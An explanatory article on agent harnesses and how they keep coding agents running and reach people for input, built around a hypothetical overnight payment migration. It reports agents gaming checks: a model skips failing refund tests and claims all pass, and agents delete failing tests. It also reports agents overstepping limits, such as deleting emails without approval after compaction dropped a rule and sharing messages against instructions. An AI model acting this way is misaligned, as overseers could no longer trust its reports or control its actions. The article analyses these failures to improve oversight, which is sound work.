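# Agent harnesses that keep an AI system running and let it ask people for input

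## What an agent harness does

An agent harness is the program around a language model that turns the model's text into actions. It builds each request to the model, runs the commands and makes the file edits in the model's reply, stores the history, and determines when to continue and when to return control to a person. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are current harnesses used mainly for writing software. The model and harness together make an agent, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) expresses as "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness". The book traces the term "harness" to the horse's harness, which lets a person steer a much stronger animal.

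A model by itself only maps input to output. Pan, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, write this as *y* = LM*ₘ*(*c*), where model *m* receives a context *c* and returns an output *y*. If *y* contains an instruction to delete a file, the file remains until another program reads the instruction and carries it out. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, therefore calls the model's reply "a request, not a decision". This matters for human control because ordinary code handles the request and can refuse it, delay it, or show it to a person first.

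The choice of harness also affects how well the work goes. Pan and colleagues tested one harness design on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. It succeeded on 36.0 percent of them as program code, and on 57.3 percent when the researchers gave the same rules to Codex as written instructions. An automated process had tuned the code version around a different model, which may explain part of the gap, but the model alone probably doesn't account for a difference that large.

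Suppose a small web shop takes payments through an old software library, and its owner wants an agent to move the shop to a new one. The owner starts the job at 22:00 and comes back at 07:00. Most of the work is routine. The agent has to find every place where the code calls the old library, rewrite it, and run the tests. But only the owner can decide whether old refund records must stay readable after the move, because that depends on what the shop owes its customers and its accountant, which the agent can't learn from the code.

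### The loop

The core of a harness is short enough to write out.

```
history = [the owner's task]

repeat:
    request = instructions + list of tools + history
    reply   = model(request)
    add reply to history

    if reply contains no tool call:
        show reply to the person
        stop                              # control returns

    for each tool call in reply:
        verdict = check_permission(call)  # allow, refuse or ask
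        if verdict is "ask":
            verdict = ask_person(call)
        if verdict is "allow":
            result = run(call)
        else:
            result = "refused, not performed"
        add result to history
```

At 22:00 the history holds one message. The harness puts its standing instructions and a description of the available tools before that message and sends everything to the model. The first reply will probably contain a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its arguments. Here it would be a search for the old library's name. The harness checks that the search is allowed, runs it, adds the list of matching files to the history and sends everything to the model again. A step is one request to the model plus the tool runs that result from it.

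Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* follows a smaller job, fixing some failing tests, through the same cycle. In its first reply, the model requests a run of the test suite, and three tests fail. In its second, it reads two files. In its third, it edits one of them and reruns the tests, which now pass. Its fourth reply is plain text with no tool call, so the loop ends.

A refusal does not end the run. The model receives the rejection as the result of its tool call and, according to Anthropic, typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. Because the refusal blocks only that action, the model's next request may well be to pursue the same goal another way.

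A turn is everything between the message that starts work and the moment the harness gives control back. It can hold hundreds of steps, and the shop's whole night may be a single turn. Anthropic uses the word in two senses. In its glossary for Claude Code, a turn is the complete response to a message, with any number of tool calls inside it. On its page for developers, a turn is one round trip, or step. In the second sense, a limit of two turns in the test-fixing example would stop the agent before it edited anything.

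The model keeps no memory of the job between requests, so the harness has to supply the history. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that Codex sends the entire history each time, with the newest results added at the end. If every step adds *k* words, then *n* steps send *k* + 2*k* + … + *nk* = *kn*(*n* + 1)/2 words. For 300 steps of 500 words, this is about 22.6 million words, although the last request holds only 150,000. Providers reduce the computation needed by reusing earlier work on the part of the history that has not changed.

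Reuse does not free up space in the context window, which is the limited amount of text the model can take into account at once, including its own output. When a run gets near the limit, the harness performs compaction: it replaces older conversation with a summary so that the work fits again. Anthropic warns in its glossary that instructions given only in conversation may be lost this way. In an overnight job, the instructions the owner gave at 22:00 are at risk because they are the oldest part of the conversation.

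The permission check happens before a tool call runs, while a sandbox restricts which files, programs and network addresses the agent's commands can reach as they run. If the shop's sandbox blocks the live payment service, a faulty test script cannot charge a customer's card, even if somebody approved the script. Bolin notes that the sandbox in Codex applies to the command-line tool that Codex provides, but tools that the user connects from outside must enforce their own limits.

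The pseudocode leaves out nearly everything that makes a harness hard to build, such as dropped connections, half-finished replies and a Stop button pressed in the middle of a command. Joshi, who built a desktop harness called Crewroom, lists 30 decisions about problems like these and turns each into a checklist item. Crewroom met 11 and failed 14, and Joshi did not test the other five. This is one developer's assessment of their own program, but it suggests that a harness's safeguards may not work as intended.

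### Two ways a run reaches a person

While the agent works, the person may receive two kinds of message. The harness sends approval requests, each for a particular action such as running a command. The model can also generate clarifying questions about the task, for example to find out which option the person wants or to get missing information.

Approval requests and clarifying questions can look much alike on screen, but approval requests are more reliable because a rule triggers them. A builder can require approval for every command that touches the database, and the rule will apply whatever the model produces, provided the harness reads the command correctly. A clarifying question appears only if the model generates one. If the model treats the refund records as a detail and decides how to handle them itself, nothing in the loop above will detect that. The edit that drops support for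 the old records is a file edit like any other, so a person who had approved file edits in general would never be asked about that decision.

Approval requests can mislead because the model often writes the description that the person reads, even though the harness has the exact command. Joshi points out that a dangerous command can come with a calm explanation, and suggests showing the harness's own warning first and the model's words below it.

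An agent can ask a clarifying question in two ways. The text-only message that ends a turn can be a question, as Bolin observes, and the agent then stops and waits for the next message. The model can also call a tool made for asking questions, such as the one built into Claude Code. The answer then comes back as a tool result and the turn continues.

Both routes depend on someone being there to answer. A turn is watched if a person is present to answer during it, and unwatched otherwise. An approval request in an unwatched turn waits forever unless the harness has a rule for that case. The two kinds of turn can be hard to tell apart. Joshi proposes that a harness count a turn as watched only if the message that started it carries a mark showing that the person sent it. This rule works well for turns started by a timer or another program, but less well for the shop, whose owner typed the message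 at 22:00 and then went to bed. Joshi lists a chat that keeps running after the person leaves among the cases that break the rule.

Inverted prompting, also called "reverse prompting" or "flipped interaction," is the general name for an exchange in which the agent starts and the person responds. The term fits clarifying questions best, because the person's answer gives the model information it lacks, whereas approving a request only gives it permission.

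"Inverted agent" can also mean nearly the opposite. *The Inverted Agent*, a practitioner's essay on tianpan.co, uses the term for a design in which the user writes the plan as a list of steps and the model executes each one on demand, never choosing what comes next. The essay recommends this design for work such as legal drafting, where the user is accountable for the result, but acknowledges that it is slower and more expensive. Such an agent could not move the shop to a new library overnight, because it would finish one step and wait for the owner to start the next.

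### From ReAct to the coding agents

The basic loop took shape in *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which prompted a language model to mix written thoughts with actions. It enlarged the agent's set of possible actions *A* to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language. A thought is an element of *L* that changes nothing in the outside world and only lengthens the context for the next step. For answering questions, the model had three outside actions: search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase in it, and finish with an answer. In a text game about household chores, adding thoughts raised the best success rate from 45 to 71 percent. The paper credits Inner Monologue, a slightly earlier robotics system, with the first closed loop of this kind. The model sometimes got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions, a problem later harnesses have also had to handle. Such repetition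 belonged to a class of errors that accounted for 47 percent of the failures the researchers examined on one question set. On that set, they capped runs at seven steps and switched to another prompting method if the model had not answered by then. This raised accuracy from 27.4 to 35.1 percent, compared with 33.4 percent for the other method alone. A person could edit the model's thoughts during a run, but the model had no action for asking a person anything.

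Auto-GPT, which a developer called Significant Gravitas posted on GitHub on March 30, 2023, let users choose how often to approve the agent's actions. Digital Trends' *What is Auto-GPT?* described it as software that lets an AI "self-prompt". In the early version, the person typed "y" to authorize one command, "y -N" to authorize the next N, or "n" to quit, and could also type feedback. A continuous mode removed the confirmations. The developers marked it "NOT recommended" and warned that the agent might run forever or do things the user would not have authorized. The later user guide for AutoGPT repeats the warning and lists an option that limits the number of runs. Unless users guessed a good value for N, they had to confirm either every action or none. Later coding agents added options between these two. Current versions of Claude Code, for example, start by default in a mode where a second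 model reviews most actions in the person's place. OpenAI launched the command-line version of Codex in April 2025. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the benchmark of that name, describes a structure common to Claude Code, Codex and the open framework OpenClaw: a main loop, a component that assembles the instructions, one system for all tools, a way to hand work to helper agents, and compaction for long runs.

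### Where the owner could enter the overnight run

A control point is a place in a run where a person or a fixed rule can approve, refuse, redirect or stop the agent. Someone at the keyboard has one at nearly every moment. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a key that stops the agent at once, and a way to type a correction that the model receives as soon as the running tool calls finish. Because the shop's owner is asleep, only four control points remain.

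The first opportunity for the owner's input comes before the run starts. One sentence at 22:00 saying that old refund records must stay readable would be enough, but the owner has to think of it. Claude Code offers a planning mode, in which the model can read and propose but not edit the source files. With half an hour of planning in the evening, the model might find the refund records while the owner is still awake.

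The second comes when the model requests an action. For example, at 01:10 the model might request a command that converts the refund table to the new format. If the permission rules require approval for such commands, the harness holds the command and asks the owner to approve it. The owner would see the command and a short description, and would have to work out from these that the command determines what happens to the old records.

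The third is when the model asks a question. The model might instead have reached the refund code at 00:40, found that the new library cannot read the old format, and asked the owner what they wanted. That question would have described the real decision plainly, unlike the approval request. The owner would still have been asleep, but much of the remaining work did not depend on the answer.

The fourth is at the end, at 07:00, when the owner reads the closing message and reviews the changed code. This can be enough for the code, since Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it and can restore the old version. The snapshots do not cover databases or other remote systems. If the conversion ran at 01:10 and nobody had made a separate backup, the owner may find at 07:00 that the records are gone.

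## Choosing what starts the next turn and what ends the run

The overnight run can fail by stopping early. Suppose that at 22:50 the model replies with a summary of the files it has converted and makes no tool call. The loop ends and the harness waits for a message, but the owner is asleep, so at 07:00 most of the code still calls the old library.

To avoid this, the harness has to get the next message from something other than the owner, such as a script, a second model or a timer. Each option removes a point when a person would have looked at the work, so the choice affects human control as well as how much gets done by morning.

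### From typing "continue" to a shell loop

Without automation, the person's own message triggers each turn. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* calls this a turn-based loop, which stops when Claude, the model in Claude Code, judges that it has finished or needs more context. The person keeps every control point because they can read each result before replying. In practice, the reply often just tells the system to continue. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* gives "Keep going" and "Run the benchmark again" as examples of messages worth automating. PHP Architect's *Introduction to Loop Engineering* (2026) compares a developer who works this way to a loop run by hand, which stops whenever the developer takes a break.

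In mid-2025 the programmer Geoffrey Huntley moved this job into a shell script and named the technique after Ralph Wiggum, a character in *The Simpsons*. Huntley, in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, gives the whole program in one line:

```
while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done
```

The line starts Claude Code with a file of instructions, waits for it to exit, and starts it again with the same file, forever, so the end of one turn triggers the next. Each turn begins with an empty conversation, so work carries over only through files, mainly the code and a to-do list. The instructions tell the model to pick the most important item on the list, implement it, run the tests for that part, and save the change if they pass.

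A Ralph loop starts each new turn without waiting for a person to read the last result and decide whether to go on, and it has no built-in stopping condition. Huntley used one to build a compiler for a new programming language called CURSED and reported several problems. The model sometimes missed an existing function when searching the code and wrote a second one. It also tended to write placeholders that compiled but did not do the job. Some mornings the code no longer compiled, and Huntley had to choose between discarding the changes and writing new prompts to rescue them. Huntley's own specification also defined the same keyword twice for conflicting purposes, which Huntley noticed only after a month.

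As a remedy, Huntley recommends "back pressure", meaning anything that automatically rejects bad code, such as a type checker or a test suite. But Huntley also watched the output live for bad habits to correct in the prompt, and deleted the to-do list several times when it went off track, so the results depended a good deal on expert supervision. Huntley expects the technique to get a new project about 90 percent done, but would not use it on an existing code base like the shop's.

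Anthropic's *Ralph Loop*, a plugin for Claude Code, adds stopping conditions to the technique. Each time the model tries to finish, the plugin intercepts the attempt and feeds in the prompt again, until the model outputs an agreed phrase, such as "DONE", or the loop reaches a maximum number of iterations. Only the maximum is a firm limit, since the phrase depends on the model's own judgment that the work is complete.

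### Claude Code's completion condition

Both large coding harnesses, Codex and Claude Code, added a /goal command in spring 2026. Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, described the Codex command on April 30 as OpenAI's version of the Ralph loop. Claude Code added its command in May, according to PHP Architect. A person states what should be true at the end, and the harness keeps starting turns until it is.

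The procedure in Claude Code, as Anthropic documents it, comes down to this:

```
message = condition

repeat:
    run one turn, starting from message

    if the turn failed:
        retry, pause or clear the goal
    if background work is still running:
        skip the check until a later turn

    verdict, reason = evaluator(condition, conversation so far)

    if verdict is "met":
        record success, clear the goal, stop
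    if verdict is "impossible":
        record failure, clear the goal, stop
    if several turns in a row used no tool:
        warn the person, stop, keep the goal set

    message = reason                # "not yet met"
```

The condition can be up to 4,000 characters long and is also the first instruction, so work begins as soon as the person enters it. After each turn, Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation so far to an evaluator, a separate model that judges whether the work meets the condition. By default, the evaluator is the small, fast model that Claude Code also uses for tasks such as naming sessions. It returns a verdict of "not yet met", "met" or "impossible", with a short reason. If the verdict is "not yet met", Claude Code starts another turn, and the working model uses the reason as guidance. Either of the other verdicts ends the run, and the transcript records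 which one it was.

The evaluator sees only the transcript and can't run commands or open files. If the working model writes that all tests pass, and nothing in the conversation contradicts this, the evaluator can't check whether it is true. Anthropic therefore advises people to choose conditions that Claude's own output can demonstrate, with a measurable end state, a named check such as a test command, and any constraints on how to reach that state.

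With this command, the harness no longer returns control to the person after each turn. In manual mode, however, it still requests approval before any tool call that the settings do not already allow, and the shop's run could stall at the first such request. A person who wants a goal to run unattended will therefore usually turn on automatic approval of actions too.

An active goal also affects clarifying questions, because any question at the end of a turn reaches the evaluator before it reaches the person. If the agent ended a turn at 00:40 by asking whether old refund records must stay readable, the evaluator would probably return "not yet met", since the migration would be unfinished. The harness would then start another turn with the evaluator's reason instead of the owner's answer.

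If the model goes several turns in a row without using a tool, Claude Code stops the loop, prints a warning and returns control with the goal still set. This would catch a model that kept repeating its question, but not one that asked once, got no answer and carried on with a guess.

Errors can also end or pause a run. Four kinds clear the goal because only a person can fix them: a failed login when Claude Code manages the login itself, an exhausted credit balance, a conversation too long for compaction to fix, and an unavailable model. After a dropped connection or an overloaded server, an interactive session retries up to three times and then pauses. Reaching a usage limit pauses the goal immediately, but the work can resume automatically when the limit resets if the session is set to continue.

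If a background task, such as a long test run, is still going when a turn ends, Claude Code postpones the evaluation, and the task's result later starts a new turn. A task that hangs would leave the goal waiting all night, so the harness sends check-ins that prompt the model to read the output and fix or stop anything stuck. By default, the first comes 30 minutes after the turn ends, the second an hour later and the third two hours after that. An idle session gets at most three check-ins per goal between a person's messages. Earlier versions had no cap, so a stuck job could keep waking the model indefinitely.

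### Goals in Codex

OpenAI's feature looks much the same to the user, and the main difference is who judges the result. OpenAI's *Prompting* explains that the goal text is both the starting prompt and the completion criterion, and that a person can send new constraints while the work continues.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Judge of completion | A separate small model, after every turn | The working model itself |
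| Evidence the judge can use | The conversation | Files, test runs, logs and anything else its tools reach |
| Turns without a tool call | Several in a row stop the loop | One suppresses the next automatic continuation |
| Spending limit | A clause in the condition, which the evaluator judges | A token budget that the harness tracks |

The evaluator in Claude Code did not do the work, so it is not judging its own decisions, but it cannot check anything. The working model in Codex can rerun the tests, but it is grading itself. OpenAI tries to make up for this by requiring the model to carry out an audit before completion, comparing the objective with concrete evidence. Willison observes that the feature seems to consist mainly of two prompts that Codex injects at the end of a turn, one for continuing and one for reaching the budget. If so, the audit is an instruction that the model may follow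 badly.

Codex is more conservative and starts a new turn only if the goal is active and within budget, no other work is pending, and the person has no message waiting. An interruption pauses the goal. The model can start a goal or mark one complete, but only the person or the system can pause, resume or clear one. When the budget runs out, Codex is supposed to stop substantive work, summarize its progress and blockers, and name the next useful step. OpenAI distinguishes this from completing the goal.

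OpenAI's pages differ on how much supervision a goal needs. *Using Goals in Codex* presents a goal as a bounded contract that the user controls. *Follow a goal* recommends treating a goal as "a background task you don't need to monitor", because Codex stops when it is confident that it has met the stopping condition. That advice may be reasonable for a migration with a good test suite. For the shop, whether it is reasonable would depend entirely on whether the stopping condition mentions the refund records.

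### Timers and events

Some work has to wait for something external, such as a build finishing or a colleague reviewing a change. Claude Code's `/loop` command resends a prompt at intervals. The user can set the interval or leave it to the model, which after each iteration picks a delay between one minute and one hour and prints its reason. An event can also start the next turn, which avoids polling. For example, Anthropic notes that an automated test server can push a failure into the session.

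A timer removes the control point at the start of a turn. With `/goal`, a person at least started the work and knows roughly when. When a timer starts a turn at 04:00, nobody has confirmed that the job still makes sense. Under Joshi's proposed rule, such a turn would correctly count as unwatched.

Claude Code limits these loops in several ways. A scheduled prompt runs only between turns, while the session is open and idle. If several scheduled times pass during a long turn, the prompt runs once afterwards. Recurring tasks expire after seven days, so a forgotten loop doesn't run indefinitely. If the person gives no prompt, `/loop` uses a built-in one to have the model continue unfinished work and look after the current pull request (a proposed change awaiting review). Under this prompt, the model is not to start new initiatives and may take irreversible actions, such as deleting, only to continue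 something already authorized in the conversation.

Unlike a Ralph loop, which continues until somebody stops it, the self-paced version stops unless the model keeps scheduling wake-ups. The model can end the loop by calling a tool that cancels the next wake-up. If it neither cancels nor schedules one, the harness wakes it once more about 20 minutes later, and the loop ends if that iteration schedules nothing either. Stopping by default seems better for unattended work, though a model that fails to schedule its next wake-up could leave the shop half migrated.

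### A loop that never rests

Some harnesses use a heartbeat, a regular wake-up at which the agent runs through a fixed checklist and then goes idle again. Laude Institute's *Headlong* (August 2026), a collaboration with MIT, has no checklist or idle time. Its core is under 10,000 lines of Bash, the language of Huntley's one-liner. A loop repeatedly asks a model to produce the next thought given its past thoughts. A thought can be plain text, much as in ReAct, or lead to a command. Each run schedules the next one. The model has no assigned task, so it also generates its own projects.

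In Headlong, messages from people arrive as observations, which the harness adds to the stream of thoughts. What the model generates next determines whether and when anyone gets a reply. Messages do not have the priority they have in Codex, where a waiting message holds back the automatic continuation. In Headlong the turn is therefore no longer a control point, because control never returns to a person and the model does not have to respond to an instruction.

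The Laude team shared one such agent, named Audel, over Slack, Telegram and a mobile app for several weeks. On its first day, it sent a colleague an unrequested audit of eight stale branches (separate lines of work in a code repository), then corrected its own count ten minutes later. It also reviewed two colleagues' unfinished branches without being asked and found a model name written directly into the code. When another colleague asked it to pass on a message, it declined and did not answer the follow-up.

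These exchanges are pure examples of inverted prompting because nobody had set a task. They are anecdotes from the people who built the system, so they cannot show how often an unprompted message was worth the interruption.

Audel has a single stream of thoughts rather than a separate conversation with each person, and it often told one colleague what it had been doing with another, even though the team had asked it not to. The team now assumes that anything said to Audel reaches everybody. It has not studied what happens when two people give conflicting instructions. Laude Institute calls Headlong alpha research software and recommends running it in a sandbox, with its own account key that has a spending cap. Because the agent runs around the clock, that cap is the closest thing it has to a stopping condition.

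### Deciding when the work is done

The event that starts each turn can be chosen separately from the condition that ends the run. For example, a shell loop can start each turn until a test result ends the run, or a timer can start each turn until a second model judges the work complete.

The simplest way to end a turn or a run is to let the worker declare it finished. An ordinary turn ends this way, as do runs that use the "DONE" phrase or a Codex goal. But models judge their own work leniently. In *Harness design for long-running application development*, Rajasekaran (2026) reports from work at Anthropic that agents asked to evaluate their own output tended to praise it confidently, even when a person would have seen that it was mediocre. The problem was worst in design, where no test can determine whether the result is good, but agents also judged poorly on tasks with checkable results.

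Tests avoid relying on the model's account of the results, provided that a program runs them and reads the output. In Claude Code, a person can set up a Stop hook, a script that the harness runs whenever a turn is about to end, and that script can run the test suite. But tests cover only what somebody thought to test, and an agent with write access can edit them. PHP Architect warns that code can pass its tests without being a good solution, and that people still have to check whether it is one.

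A separate evaluator can judge things that no test covers, but how well depends on what it can see. The `/goal` evaluator reads a transcript. Others can open the finished program and use it, which costs more.

Limits on turns, time or money end a run whatever its state, but how reliably they do so depends on how they are enforced. The plugin for Ralph loops has an iteration limit that a program enforces, and an account key can have a spending cap. In Claude Code's `/goal`, a person can add a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns", but the evaluator judges that clause from the conversation, like any other part of the condition. A limit on turns also does little to control cost, because one turn can contain hundreds of steps. For an overnight job, it makes sense to set a spending cap outside the conversation as well.

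### What separate planning and testing add

Rajasekaran tested a separate evaluator in a three-agent experiment that Anthropic published in March 2026. A planner expanded a prompt of one to four sentences into a full specification. A generator built the program one feature at a time. An evaluator clicked through the running program in a browser, as a user would, and graded it. If any grade fell below its threshold, the generator had to fix the problems. Before each stage, the generator and evaluator agreed in writing on what "done" would mean. They set 27 criteria for one stage of the first project.

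That project was a tool for making simple video games. Rajasekaran gave the same one-sentence prompt to a single agent and to the three-agent harness, both using Claude Opus 4.5. The single agent's program looked plausible, and characters appeared on the screen, but nothing in the game responded to the controls. The three-agent version cost more than 20 times as much. It planned 16 features over ten stages and produced a game that Rajasekaran could play, although the physics were rough and a wall blocked part of the level.

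For the second project, a music production program that runs in a browser, Rajasekaran used the newer Opus 4.6 and simplified the harness. The generator no longer worked in stages, and the evaluator tested the program only after a full build. The run took about four hours, including more than two hours of uninterrupted building, and cost $124 in model usage. In its first report, the evaluator found that users could not drag clips along the timeline, and in its second, that the record button switched on and off without capturing sound. Someone who read only the generator's closing message might well have thought both features were finished.

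In early runs, the evaluator identified real problems but then reasoned that they were minor and approved the work. Rajasekaran read its logs, found where its judgments differed from their own, and rewrote its instructions over several rounds. It still missed bugs in deeply nested features. Rajasekaran concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost when the task is beyond what the model can do reliably alone. That limit had already moved between Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and has probably moved again since.

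This is good evidence that an evaluator can find unfinished work, but it comes from two projects, and the harness's designer was the judge. The evaluator also used the program, so we can infer little from it about how well `/goal` would do with only a transcript.

In September, *Harness-of-Harness* (Yan, Su and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger test of a similar division of labor. It put a loop of planning, coding and testing around existing harnesses without changing them. In each iteration, a planner picks a small set of goals, which should combine repairs with some new capability. Only the developer role may edit the software. A tester then examines a frozen copy and records each requirement as verified or as a gap. A requirement without sufficient evidence counts as a gap.

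The researchers tried this with three pairs of harness and model: Codex with GPT-5.5, OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and Pi with MiniMax-M3. After three iterations, the relative gain over the plain harness averaged 52.25 percent across nine results, one for each pair on each of three benchmarks. The gains varied widely. Codex gained about 10 percent on a benchmark in which agents rebuild a program from its compiled version, while Pi gained 83 percent on FrontierSWE, a set of difficult engineering tasks scored by win rate against other configurations.

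The plain harness also had only one pass at each task, so some of the gain could come from working longer. Yan and colleagues checked this with Codex on 45 game-building tasks by giving the plain harness more passes, each started by an automatic prompt to continue.

| Development passes | Plain Codex, told to continue | Codex with Harness-of-Harness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.58 | 59.71 |
| 2 | 54.99 | 64.84 |
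| 3 | 58.24 | 71.52 |

The full method scored roughly 22 points higher than the plain harness did on its first pass. Two extra passes raised the plain harness by almost 9 points, and the other 13 came from how the work was organized. Spending more on the model does not explain those 13 points, because two iterations of the full method used fewer tokens (the word fragments that providers bill for) than three plain passes and still scored higher. When the researchers kept the loop but withheld the tester's evidence from the planner, the score fell by 6.28 points.

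Harness-of-Harness ends after a fixed number of iterations, without checking whether the software is finished. On FrontierSWE, the researchers let Codex continue for ten iterations and compared the versions with each other and with the plain harness. The win rate was 39 percent after three iterations, 76 percent after nine and 73 percent after ten, so the last version was not quite the best. Rajasekaran also sometimes preferred a middle version of a design to the final one. A run that ends at a limit should therefore keep its earlier versions.

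In the longest run, agents using Codex with the newer GPT-5.6-Sol built a first-person shooter game over several days and more than 70 iterations. People intervened only to restore network or model access. By iteration 70, the agents had closed 65 of 81 recorded issues. They had also reopened 17 issues after later changes broke something the tester had already verified. If the run could end only when no issues were open, it would have had to continue past that point, and each further change could have reopened more.

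Yan and colleagues ran each configuration once per task, but two runs of the same harness can differ. *What Does a Harness Buy?*, published in October 2026, accounted for this variation by rerunning every model. It tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and the much simpler mini-SWE-agent on a standard set of software repairs. On a subset of hard tasks, each harness was best for at least one model, and no two harnesses differed in their average over the seven models. These results weaken claims that one product's harness is better than another's. They conflict less with Harness-of-Harness, where the gains came from adding rounds of planning and testing to a harness and appeared on all three benchmarks for all three pairs.

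### Two conditions for the shop

The shop's owner might type this at 22:00:

```
/goal The shop uses the new payment library and all tests pass.
```

Suppose 23 files call the old library and the shop has 212 tests, all of which pass before the work starts. The model installs the new library and rewrites the checkout page to use it. Nine refund tests now fail. The model marks them as skipped and runs the suite again. This time 203 tests pass, 9 are skipped and none fail. The model ends by saying that the shop uses the new library and that all tests pass. The evaluator finds support for both claims in the transcript and returns "met" at 22:50. Yet 22 files still call the old library, and refunds no longer have any working tests. A stricter evaluator might object to the skipped tests, but the condition does not forbid them.

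A sounder condition takes a few more minutes to write. In this one, "oldpay" is the old library's name, and "start" is a label that the owner has attached to the version of the code at 22:00:

```
/goal Meet all of these, and show the output of checks 1 to 3
after the last edit:
1. A search of src/ for "oldpay" finds only files that
   QUESTIONS.md lists.
2. npm test exits 0, runs at least 212 tests and skips none.
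3. git diff start -- tests/ shows no existing test edited
   or deleted.
4. No command has changed stored payment or refund data. If the
   move needs such a change, leave that code as it is and write
   the question for the owner in QUESTIONS.md.
Or stop after 40 turns and list what remains.
```

The first three checks close the gaps in the weak condition. The fourth covers the decision that only the owner can make, and it works even if the owner hasn't thought of the refund records. It also lets the run finish with a question unanswered. Without that exception, the evaluator would keep returning "not yet met" because of the refund code, and the easiest way for the model to finish would be to make the decision itself.

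The model could still abuse the exception by listing files that it just found difficult, but the owner would see a suspiciously long list in the morning. If a Stop hook ran the first three checks, they would no longer depend on the transcript. The fourth needs stronger protection, because the evaluator reads the conversation only after a turn has ended. If a command converted the refund table at 01:10, a verdict at 02:00 would come too late, so the owner should also use a sandbox that cannot reach the live database.

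## Keeping the task intact across full context windows and crashes

A harness needs to keep the stopping condition, the owner's other instructions and a record of what the agent has done, but it can lose them in two ways during a nine-hour run. If the context window fills up, the harness has to discard part of the conversation, so it keeps important text in files and adds it back when the model needs it. The process running the loop can also stop, for example because the computer restarts, and lose whatever it held only in memory. To recover from this, the harness writes each action to a log before carrying it out.

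### How a harness makes room

Anthropic's *Context editing* describes one form of compaction. After each reply, the software counts the tokens in use. Once the count passes a threshold, 100,000 by default, the software prompts the model to write a summary under five headings: the task, the current state, discoveries, next steps, and other context to preserve. The summary then replaces the entire history. In Anthropic's example, this shrinks the conversation to 2,000 to 3,000 tokens. The prompt mentions the person's constraints and preferences, but they survive only if the model recognizes them and copies them into the summary.

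If the model has just made a tool call that has no result yet, the software deletes the call before requesting the summary and relies on the model to make it again. If the deleted call was a question for the owner, the owner may never see it unless the model asks again.

The same page describes a less drastic method, which clears old tool results but keeps the rest of the conversation. It removes the oldest results first, leaves a placeholder for each, and by default keeps only the three most recent. Anthropic intends this for results that the agent can fetch again, such as the contents of a file. But when an owner answers a question by clicking an option instead of typing a message, the answer can also be a tool result, and clearing can delete it unless the builder lists that tool as exempt.

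Larger windows make this rarer. Many current Claude models have a window of one million tokens, and Anthropic says compaction in Claude Code works the same way at that size. The shop's migration might need one or two summaries in a night, or none.

Even one summary can omit a rule. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) forced compaction at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens while agents worked on long tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same at every threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller context window, scored 0.38 at replicating research papers when the threshold was lowest and about 0.60 when it was 260,000 tokens or more.

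One of the tasks, rebuilding an existing program, came with three rules: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. The agent could recover its progress by rereading its files, but the rules were only in the conversation. In real sessions between users and coding agents, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

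The rule counts come from only two programs, and another model judged what was missing. An agent may also still obey a rule that its summary omits. But *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes a case in which an omission led an agent to break a rule. A user asked the agent to suggest emails to delete and added "Don't act until I tell you to." The agent complied at first, but the summary then left out that sentence and described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. When the user told the agent to continue, it deleted ten emails without approval.

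In the same work, at most 28.6 percent of users' constraints survived compaction in a set of natural coding sessions. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports an average of 17 percent across the whole test suite. These losses are much larger than those in the program-rebuilding task, perhaps because, as Salle and colleagues note, the suite mostly tested open-weight models with smaller windows. A separate pass that extracted the constraints and attached them to the new context preserved most of them.

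### Starting again from written notes

A harness can also discard the whole conversation and start a new agent with an empty context window and a handoff file that describes the state of the work and the next steps. Anthropic calls this a context reset, and each turn of a Ralph loop works in much the same way. Unlike an agent that continues after compaction, the new agent isn't affected by a long, muddled conversation, but it has only the information in the notes and files, and reading them takes time and tokens.

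Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) describes a design that relies on written notes. Anthropic's engineers had found that even Claude Opus 4.5, running in a loop with compaction, could not build a good copy of the claude.ai website from a one-line request. The model often tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature. In the next session, it had to guess what had happened and spend much of its time getting the program to work again. Later in a project, it would start a new session, see that a lot already worked, and declare the job finished.

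The design begins with an initializer session, which has its own prompt and prepares the project for all the others. It writes a script called `init.sh`, a progress file, and a list of features. It also makes a first commit, a saved version of the code in the version-control system Git. For the website, the list had more than 200 features, each with steps for testing it and a mark showing that it did not work yet. An entry for the shop might look like this:

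```
{
  "description": "Staff can open a refund made before the move",
  "steps": ["Open an order from last month",
            "Select its refund",
            "Check that the amount and date appear"],
  "passes": false
}
```

The list addresses both failures. A session can work on one small item instead of the whole site, and it can't easily mistake partial progress for completion while 150 items still have `"passes": false`. According to AI Engineer's notes on a 2026 conference talk about this design, the team chose JSON because its models were less likely to overwrite it.

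Every later session begins with a fixed routine. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, its current guide, still recommends much of the same procedure. For the shop, it would go roughly like this:

1. Check which directory the agent may work in.
2. Read the progress file, the feature list and the recent commits.
3. Start the shop with `init.sh` and test a basic purchase before changing anything.
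4. Choose one item that does not pass, implement it and test it.
5. Update the list, write a progress note and commit the code.

Testing a purchase first matters because the previous session may have left something broken, and adding new work would make the fault harder to find. The last step leaves the code ready for another developer to take over. The prompt also states that removing or editing tests is unacceptable. Osmani (2026), in *Long-running Agents*, describes this rule as a guard against a very common failure, in which an agent deletes failing tests so that the rest pass.

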